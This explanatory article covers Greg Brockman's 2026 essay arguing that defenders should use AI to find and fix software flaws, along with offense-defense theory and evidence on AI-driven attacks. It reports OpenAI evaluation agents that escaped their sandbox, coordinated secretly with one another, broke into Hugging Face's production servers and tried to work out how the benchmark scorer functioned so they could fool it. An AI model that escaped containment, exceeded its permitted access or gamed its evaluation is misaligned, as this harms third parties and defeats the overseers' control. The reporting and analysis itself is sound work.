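# Greg Brockman's argument that more AI is the answer to AI cybercrime

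## What did Brockman say, and what prompted it?

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In mid-August 2026 he published *The Defender's Window*, an essay about computer security, on his personal blog. He argued that AI will soon let ordinary attackers find and combine flaws that have sat in the world's software for years. The people who run that software can use the same kind of AI to find and fix the flaws first, he wrote, but only if companies start now and move quickly. He also called for basic security measures, such as tight permissions and separated networks.

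The blunter version of this argument comes from a Gizmodo headline, *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI*. The article also credited Brockman with the view that "AI offense is dominating human defense". Neither the headline's wording nor that phrase is in his essay. Brockman was writing about what attackers will soon be able to do, and the day after the essay appeared he told the television channel CNBC that defenders "have an upper hand", which is close to the opposite. The headline does have some basis, since most of the essay's ten recommendations involve using AI.

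### Some vocabulary

A small office building might have a gate latch that doesn't catch, a ladder left in the yard, and a broken lock on a second-floor window. Nobody has repaired the lock because nobody can reach the window from the street. A building inspector would call each of these problems minor, but a burglar who notices all three can walk through the gate, pick up the ladder and climb in.

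A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. An exploit chain is several vulnerabilities that together give access none would give alone. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and remediation is the whole job of writing the patch, installing it and checking that it worked. Security people also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is one that the software's maker hasn't discovered, so no fix exists. An N-day is public knowledge and usually has a fix, but it stays open wherever nobody has installed the fix.

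Chains matter to Brockman's argument because security teams never have time to fix every flaw. They triage reported flaws, sorting them by whether they are real and how urgent they are, and the minor ones can wait for years. This is reasonable as long as attackers rarely have the patience to combine three or four trivial flaws into something serious, but Brockman worries that AI can keep working long enough to do it.

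The AI here is an agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal on its own, whereas a chatbot would answer one question and stop. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and their makers mostly run them on their own computers, so they can refuse a customer or cut one off. But anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, run them and alter them, and the maker can't take them back.

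### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 prompted the essay. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They did this without any human telling them to, and were looking for material that would help them cheat.

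The incident involved two models, according to OpenAI's technical report. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The other, an unnamed research model, did most of the work. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it.

Accounts differ on when the incident began, mainly because they count different things. The outside investigators start with the test runs that OpenAI launched from July 7. OpenAI's report starts with July 8, when the agents gained internet access. Hugging Face's own timeline, as excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers actions from 02:28 UTC on July 9 (still the evening of July 8 in California) to July 13. That is why Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says the campaign lasted "four and a half days". The agents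 spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. The two companies' reports fit together as follows.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags odd activity. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI takes the service offline. |
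| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the live machinery that serves its users. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose AI was behind it. |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own research systems starts an internal investigation. |
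| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and informs the company. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |

The best figures on scale come from three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In one cluster of machines, they had the equivalent of administrator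 access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets.

The agents' goal is less settled than most retellings suggest. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*), and OpenAI (2026) gave much the same account in its first statement. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Their reading probably deserves more weight, since Hugging Face had only the traces left on its side. But the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and had no mandate to look at what happened after July 13.

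Hugging Face caught the intrusion using its own AI, a language model that was already sorting its security alerts, which showed a pattern that pointed to a break-in. The company closed the paths the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then used a Chinese open-weight model to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, a job that it says would usually take days. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity. That may be slightly too much credit, because Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on July 12, for reasons they couldn't determine. OpenAI halted the evaluation, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

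OpenAI concedes in its report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The clearest was the June 27 alert. Even after the July 5 discovery, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand that the agents were coordinating, and the evaluations were running again two days later.

### From the incident to the essay

Brockman made the core of his argument within days. OpenAI's statement of July 21 called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and urged defenders to apply for access to its models. That same week, Brockman spoke to journalists at a roundtable in New York. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called the incident "indicative of just the moment that we're in" and asked whether defenders could "spend 10 times as much compute" (computing power) on making software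 secure. This was the closest he came to explicitly saying "more AI". On August 10, OpenAI's announcement *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), about its program for giving cyber-capable models to vetted defenders, described defenders as having "a narrowing window to prepare".

The essay followed six days later. Gizmodo and The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* date it to a Sunday, which makes it August 16, but other outlets give August 17.

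Brockman opens with the Hugging Face incident, which he presents as a preview of what "a typical threat actor" will be able to do in the coming months. Agents had broken into two companies' systems by combining flaws nobody knew about with passwords and keys that had leaked online. He concludes from this that every company's "tech debt", the accumulated shortcuts and neglected repairs in its software, hides significant flaws.

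Brockman sees urgency because defenders have limited time before attackers catch up, a period he calls the defender's window. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them a head start. Since then, other companies had released open-weight models with cyber capabilities that Brockman places "only a few months behind the frontier", and he expected another at the end of August. The essay doesn't name that model, but The Next Web followed the essay's link to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

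His hope for the longer run is more tentative. He writes that security will remain a game of cat and mouse, but that AI "may shift its economics" in the defenders' favor. His reasons are that OpenAI is starting to train models to write code more secure than any human's, and that its models are strong at mathematical proof, which could allow wider use of formal verification (proving that software meets a written specification). People have long known how to do this in principle but have found it impractical for most software.

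The essay's only evidence beyond the incident itself is a story about an AI finding and fixing 13 problems on Brockman's personal website. Brockman then turns to OpenAI's own defenses and admits that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", which most coverage passed over. The Next Web, which built its story on that sentence, pointed out that at the end of July OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and spread the work across other teams. As the outlet said, the sequence doesn't prove a connection.

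Brockman describes OpenAI's defenses in four parts:

- Models check code changes for vulnerabilities and help developers repair them before release.
- Models look first at almost all security alerts. Some automatic responses follow, within limits, and people keep the decisions with the largest consequences.
- Models continuously search OpenAI's own systems for routes that an attacker could take.
- The company invests in "fundamentals", including least privilege (giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs) and layers of protection independent enough that several would have to fail at once for a catastrophe.

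The phrase "more AI" leaves out the fourth item, classic controls such as network isolation and safe patching. In the essay, Brockman expects these to be "more important than ever".

After listing the ten steps for other organizations, Brockman asks AI companies, security vendors and software maintainers to share the flaws they confirm and the fixes that work. He ends by saying that there is an opportunity now, and that the result depends on whether the industry rallies.

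Brockman gave the CNBC interview on Monday, August 17. Asianet Newsable quotes him saying that defenders have the upper hand because they can take the tools attackers would use to look for vulnerabilities and "find them first and fix them". This claim is more confident than anything in the essay, and it doesn't follow on its own, because either side could find the vulnerabilities first if both had the same tool. The essay adds the missing premise that the two sides have different tools for a few months.

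### The open letter and the September campaign

Other organizations joined the argument on August 27 in OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, whose signatories included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others. The letter uses Brockman's phrase "the defenders' window" and sets out three principles: that security as currently practiced won't be enough, that more defenders need cyber-capable AI, and that the response has to be collective and global. It then makes requests of four groups.

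- Every organization should make cyber defense an immediate priority for its leadership, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and hold what it buys and builds to a higher standard, including code written by AI. Where patching would interrupt an essential service, it should put other protections around the system and check that they work.
- Security and technology companies should test defenses continuously against frontier AI, make AI-powered protection usable for operators of critical infrastructure, and judge themselves by how many organizations they protect and how fast attacks are contained.
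- Governments should share intelligence about threats, pay for the defense of essential services that lack staff or money, widen access to defensive AI and "impose costs on attackers".
- Frontier AI companies should provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and hands-on help.

The letter says much more than the essay about who pays and about organizations that can't manage alone, such as hospitals and water utilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* noted that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and named no specific investments.

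A week later, on September 3, Brockman hosted about 300 security leaders at OpenAI's headquarters and announced that the company would commit $1 billion to help defenders of essential services, starting in the United States. OpenAI's *Intelligence at Work* advertised the event's public keynote under the title of his essay. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the money takes the form of subsidized access to OpenAI's models, training, technical support and partnerships, which the company aims to see used within six months. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) added that many of the organizations defending these services are also short of people who understand the physical systems they have to protect.

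Brockman gave several interviews around the time of the keynote, which add points missing from the essay. On September 1 he spoke at a conference held by the security company CrowdStrike. CRN's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) reports that he compared the incident to a time traveler who came back to describe the threats ahead. He called it "a fairly mild version of what could be possible", since no human had been trying to craft an attack. He also said that security would have to change as much within six to 12 months as it had since the internet began. He welcomed the wider spread of AI capabilities because he considers concentrated power worse. That spread is part of what closes the window, and his policy is to use the delay well rather than prolong it indefinitely.

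Brockman faced the hardest questions in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in early September. He advised every company to treat its security as a "proactive incident", responding as if a break-in had already happened and giving only critical business operations higher priority. He said OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing the company and had run Astra, its newest model, against its own systems. The interviewer asked why OpenAI, which had been talking about cyber-capable models since February, hadn't run one against its own test environment earlier.

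Brockman replied that earlier models would have achieved much less. He conceded that a couple of months before "could have also been the time", and said that the instinct to restrict access to such models had slowed defenders down. He also mentioned that OpenAI had begun designing a more secure test environment in the first quarter of the year. His point about earlier models is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own report that, by late June, its agents were already finding unknown flaws in an internal OpenAI service and taking control of it. Models that could do that could presumably also have found at least some of the same flaws for defenders, if asked.

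By mid-September Brockman was drawing two lessons from the incident. Exame (2026) reports that, on a Bloomberg podcast published on September 14, he said OpenAI had to raise its standards for safety during development, and had slowed several runs and gone through a very painful overhaul of its processes. The lesson for everyone else was that today's models can get into a company's production systems, and that many models would be able to do so, perhaps within six months. This is the most checkable version of his forecast, and the six months end around mid-March 2027.

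## Why might more AI help defenders more than attackers?

Brockman expects attackers to have much the same AI as defenders within months. Telling defenders to use more of it is good advice only if they gain more from it than attackers do. He never sets out his reasons formally, but his essay and OpenAI's later writing contain most of this argument:

1. The skill that finds a flaw for an attack also finds it for a repair.
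2. Defenders can use stronger models before attackers get them.
3. Defenders can show their agents source code and internal systems that outsiders usually can't see.
4. A repaired flaw stays repaired.
5. The number of flaws is finite, so defenders who spend enough can shrink the stock until attackers struggle to find any.

A skill that attackers and defenders share favors neither side, but OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* names two "structural advantages" that could favor defenders: early use of frontier models and direct access to their own code. Access to code should last longer than the head start on models, though it helps little with open-source software, which anyone can read. It may also matter less over time, because AI is getting better at working out how a program functions without its source code (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity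 Landscape*).

Brockman's long-run hope depends on repairs being permanent, though he doesn't say so. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it until somebody fixes it, but the fix then stops every attacker from using that flaw wherever people install it, so defenders' work accumulates.

At the July roundtable, Brockman said defenders might "spend 10 times as much compute" as anyone else. He offered the figure as a goal, according to Forlini, and gave no calculation for it. A lead in computing power could outlast the lead in models, since an attacker who downloads an equally good model still has to pay to run it. Brockman made a similar point at the same event, saying open models aren't "magically cheap" because they need the same hardware as other models.

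### The attacker needs only one way in

The classic objection is that a defender has to close every way into a system, while an attacker needs to find only one.

This example uses invented numbers. A company's software has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others. If *k* flaws remain, the attacker misses all of them with probability 0.9^*k*, so the chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.9^*k*. The last column doubles the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 20%.

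| Flaws fixed | Flaws left | Chance of a break-in at 10% per flaw | Chance of a break-in at 20% per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 90 | 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 95 | 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 99 | 1 | 10% | 20% |

The first 50 repairs barely reduce the risk. A company that has fixed 90 flaws still loses about two times in three, but the four repairs that take it from 95 to 99 cut the risk from 41% to 10%. If the argument for more AI is right, it is because AI makes it affordable to fix nearly all the flaws.

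A better attacker raises a company's risk, but a company that has fixed most of its flaws can bring that risk back down. When the attacker's rate of finding flaws doubles, the company with five flaws left can get its risk back below 41% by fixing three more. More attackers have much the same effect as better ones. If two attackers search independently, and each has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them finds it.

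The model leaves out chains, attacks that combine several flaws because no single one is enough. Suppose an attacker needs any two of the five remaining flaws. At a rate of 10% the chance of success is only 8%, but at 20% it is 26%, so doubling the attacker's skill more than triples that chance. This is roughly Brockman's worry about minor flaws. The model also leaves out new code. If the company with five flaws left ships a release that adds five more, the attacker's chance of success goes back up to 65%.

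The model also assumes that an attacker who gets in has succeeded, although Hugging Face caught its intruders after they got in. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) calculates the chance that an attacker gets through several layers of defense. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability *p*^*n*, and at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a success. By the same formula, about 25 such layers would hold a million attempts to similar odds, so the defender needs two and a half times as many layers to withstand 200,000 times as many attempts.

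Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once they break a layer, they can get through it again until the defender notices. With 15 layers that take an average of 20 attempts each to break, and a 5% chance of detection at every attempt, 100,000 attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of even one success. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

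These results probably favor defenders too much, because they assume that the layers fail independently, and one stolen administrator password can open several layers at once. Still, the results suggest that some of the money for finding flaws would be better spent on separating systems and monitoring them, which is unglamorous work that Brockman's essay also covers.

### What the theory says about cost

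Military scholars use the term "offense-defense balance" for whether attack or defense takes fewer resources. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that scholars seem to lean toward thinking offense has the advantage in cyberspace but have reached no consensus.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on each side's benefits minus its costs, not on costs alone. Slayton accepts that when both sides search for randomly scattered flaws in a vast system, the defender is unlikely to find them all first. But a well-run organization has complete access to its own systems, and it can check code before release and keep scanning afterward. Slayton attributes most failures of cyber defense up to that point to failures of management.

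Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment. Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the program back by less than three months. Breaking into the computers was easier than learning how the centrifuges worked, which took human spies. Slayton concludes that the balance between offense and defense is meaningful only for a particular operation between particular adversaries. The estimates are now more dated than the method, because skilled labor made up most of the costs on both sides and AI is making some of that labor cheap.

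Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more, which is closer to Brockman's question. In their model of zero-days, each side searches the same software at random. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws is the number it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

More investment by both sides helps attackers first and defenders later. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has about nine that the defender doesn't know about. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to nine at 90 and zero at 100. At low levels of investment, the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender has found so many that the attacker can find hardly any new ones.

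At Brockman's ten-to-one ratio, with the defender always finding ten times as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker's haul peaks at 2.5 instead of 25. But ten times the compute won't find ten times the flaws, because the easy ones are found first. The result also depends on both sides investing. If the defender stays at 10 while the attacker goes from 10 to 50, the haul rises from 9 to 45. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines this problem for "trailing-edge" organizations, which are slow to adopt new technology.

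Garfinkel and Dafoe applied their model to automated flaw-finding and called the short-term effect ambiguous. They expected defenders to win in the long run if tools could find most of the flaws in a system faster than programmers added new ones. They also noted that AI tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders because they can fix the flaws that both sides find. Guo and colleagues suspect instead that attackers and defenders may find different flaws, even when the defender searches harder, because AI searches have a random element. Running two models over the same code and comparing the flaws they find would help settle this disagreement.

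*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, raises a problem for the tenfold figure in particular. Older security software cost almost nothing to run, so defenders could run it everywhere. The best AI models cost much more, and they do better the longer they run. Defenders have to pay to search everything they own, while attackers pay to search only the part they choose.

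Suppose a company has ten equally large systems and spreads ten times the attacker's compute evenly across them. If the attacker puts all its compute into one system, the two sides have equal compute there. To keep an advantage, the company needs a larger lead or a good guess about which system the attacker will choose.

Defenders could reduce the cost of searching for flaws in two ways. Companies that use the same software can split the cost, which they would effectively do by sharing findings as Brockman asks. AI is also getting cheaper. According to Withers, the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so a search that only the richest companies can afford today may soon be cheap enough to run everywhere. But attackers will have better AI by then, and Withers thinks complex software contains an "effectively inexhaustible" supply of flaws as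 long as people keep writing it the way they do now. If so, defenders can't meaningfully shrink that supply in most existing software, however much anyone spends.

Withers still calls the outcome "not predetermined". It will differ from tool to tool and depend on decisions such as whether governments fund AI research that helps defense more than offense, how well AI companies protect their models from theft, and who is liable when those models cause harm.

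### The case that attackers gain more

Guo and colleagues make the most systematic case for the contrary view, that AI will help attackers more in the short term. Most defensive tools can also be used to attack. An agent that tests a company's defenses can plan an attack on them, and one that can write patches can write exploits. Attackers can also start using unreliable AI sooner, because they can try again when an exploit fails, while a defender whose AI blocks legitimate traffic or installs a bad patch has broken a working service.

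Some of their evidence is out of date. In April 2025, they found almost no use of AI to install fixes, and the best systems solved a little over half the problems on a standard test of fixing ordinary bugs. Their point about mistakes doesn't depend on those numbers, but it weakens as models become more reliable.

Guo and colleagues think the balance could move toward defenders in the longer run, through early access to new models, automatically checked patches and software with provable guarantees. But they think attackers benefit first, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Brockman thinks defenders are ahead now and will lose their lead if they waste it. Much of the difference arises because he assumes that defenders get better tools first, whereas in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model both sides get them at the same time. His case that defenders are ahead now therefore rests heavily on a head start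 that he expects to last only months.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled people has until now forced attackers to choose between a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on many. Agents could make tailored attacks cheap enough to try on everyone. Even an agent that fails 999 times in 1,000 would get into about ten companies if it tried 10,000. The 100-flaw illustration leaves this out because it covers a single company, and a criminal who only wants money doesn't care which company it is.

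Their remedy is close to Brockman's. They consider safeguards on AI models useless against anyone running an open-weight model, so they want defenders to build attacking agents. Developers would confine these agents to closely monitored test environments, then use what they learn to train other agents that can only defend. OpenAI's test in July was also supposed to confine its agents but failed to, so this plan needs much better containment than OpenAI had.

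Other researchers dispute the idea that AI must favor attackers. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that defense has more to gain from automation because offense depends on creative deception. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran contests in which competing AI agents both attacked and defended, and concluded that an offensive advantage "is not an inevitability" when both sides work under the same constraints. These contests leave out much of what slows real defenders, such as staged patch releases and software that breaks when one part of it changes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment backed by about 30 governments, also treats it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

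### A first test

Part of this argument has been tested in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, began Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding flaws than any on public sale. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 companies that had access with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude.

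Relative to the Chinese firms, the companies with Mythos more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and the increase was largest for high-impact flaws. Their own teams went from finding about four flaws a month per company to finding 32. The companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is good evidence that giving defenders a better model leads to more repairs, at least at companies with the staff and money of Apple or Microsoft.

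It is much weaker evidence that attackers are running out of flaws. The share of these companies' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds because the companies were disclosing so many more flaws. The number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month across the group. Mosk notes that any real drop would take time to appear, because most of the exploits attackers were using predated the project. The figures are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

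Another of Mosk's findings suggests that many flaws remain undiscovered. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, reported roughly three times as many flaws in these companies' products as before, and most of the increase came from newcomers. If the companies had been close to finding every flaw, outsiders should have been finding fewer. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, even some of the world's best-defended companies still seem to be some way from the point where searching harder leaves attackers little to find.

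### What would prove the premises wrong

All five premises are empirical, although the claim that defenders can shrink the stock also relies on the arithmetic above.

| Premise | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The same skill serves attack and repair | Models keep getting better at exploiting flaws without getting much better at writing fixes that work |
| Defenders have stronger models first | Attackers regularly use models as capable as the best ones available to defenders, whether through theft, open release or misuse of commercial accounts |
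| Access to code and systems helps defenders | With equal compute, agents working from outside find as many usable flaws as agents that can read the source code |
| A repaired flaw stays repaired | A large share of fixes fail, get undone by later changes or introduce new flaws of their own |
| Enough spending shrinks the stock | After years of heavy searching, the same effort still turns up serious flaws at the same rate, and attackers find as many zero-days as before |

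## Are AI-driven attacks already outrunning human defenders?

Brockman's advice assumes that defenders still have some time. If criminals using AI agents were already breaking in faster than people could respond, most companies would have heard of the defender's window too late to use it.

The evidence comes from tests of AI models, investigations of real attacks, and statistics on the number of attacks. Each kind has to be judged separately, because criminals may not have the model that did well in a test, and those who do use AI may cause no more damage than before. As of early December 2026, the test results are by far the most alarming. Attackers have also used AI agents in real break-ins, mostly by exploiting weaknesses that basic security would have removed. Attack statistics don't show a surge, though most of them end too early to show one.

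### What models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks their hacking ability using a measure called the time horizon. AISI has a set of self-contained hacking problems, with an estimate of how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of problem, in expert time, that it can solve 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The model itself might need two minutes or an hour to solve a problem of that length.

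In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which means the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold. Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran its own tests and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

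The direction is clearer than the exact figures. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its problems and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six of the problems would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the measure can no longer show how good the best models are. AISI also caps how much text a model can process on each problem, which makes the models look weaker than they are. Without the cap, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

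Short problems leave out much of the work in a real attack, such as moving from one machine to the next. To test models on that work, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

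However, both models were tested on a network with no security software and no staff watching it. They started with some access to the network and weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI wrote at the time that it couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

AISI has since tested newer models on a harder network called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Zero Energy has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, including automated security software, and AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test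 in five hours*.

On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved the simulation in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

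Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so it tested versions that customers can't simply buy. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company now.

The most important caveat is that no person or AI was investigating what Zero Energy's security software flagged. During a 15-hour run, a competent security team would have had most of a day to notice the intruder and shut it out. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results don't show that a model could evade "a capable security operations team".

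But many organizations don't have such a team. Haigh also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it's possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own.

Results were more mixed when the security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite".

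### What attackers have done with AI

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented AI attack of 2026, but no criminal was behind it. The criminal cases began with a more modest use of AI.

On May 11, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have stopped them in time. AI probably helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but people were planning the operation.

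The first documented case of automated ransomware extortion, in which attackers typically lock up a victim's data and demand payment, came in early July. Researchers at the security company Sysdig named it JADEPUFFER. Microsoft has seen only a small number of similar AI-run break-ins, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*.

In late August attackers targeted PaperCut, office software for managing printers. They combined two newly public flaws to run commands on the server without a password. GreyNoise, a security company, investigated one campaign whose operator had probably used AI to build the attack and pick targets. The operator took less than four hours to make a first intrusion, and the campaign reached at least 440 installations, but GreyNoise could identify only 12 organizations where the attacker gained full control. The campaign seems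 to have been much better at breaking in than at doing anything afterward, unless GreyNoise missed some victims.

The most widely used tool so far is ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that relies on whatever AI model the user connects to it. Its developer published it in July for professionals who test their clients' security, then withdrew it on October 8 after reports that attackers were using it, but copies still circulate. On November 13 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others, most often with cheap Chinese models.

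Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* gives more detail from the FBI's alert. The kit lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another campaign, they used a cloud backup service to reach more than 2,250 customer accounts. ARTEX was also reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission.

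Google described the most fully automated case on November 16. A system called exploit_agent identifies the flaws that new patches fix, then attacks websites that haven't installed the patches, without needing human approval. Google found the system on a server its operator had left open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The server also held data stolen from victims, so at least some of the operator's attacks had probably worked. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The system was labeled a pilot in a comment in the settings.

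These attacks mostly used old methods. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency thinks standard security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, and describes the AI tools as noisy and easy to detect, at least for now (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

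The speed is new, however. The FBI found that some attackers using ARTEX gained administrator-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. Google described another case in which agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If a noisy intruder sets off an alarm at 2 a.m. and the first analyst starts work at 8, a three-hour attack is over before anyone looks at the alarm.

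So AI-driven attacks can already outrun human defenders at organizations where nobody is on duty at night and no system responds automatically. This supports having AI check security alerts around the clock, as OpenAI does, more than it supports having AI search for unknown flaws. Fixing familiar weaknesses would have kept most of these attackers out, however fast they were.

### Has the total damage grown?

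Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers the year to June, describes a period in which attackers benefit from AI first and defenders have to catch up. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, also expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

CrowdStrike, the security company whose conference Brockman addressed in September, found that intrusions rose by about 4%, compared with a 27% rise the year before. That growth slowed while AI was getting much better at hacking.

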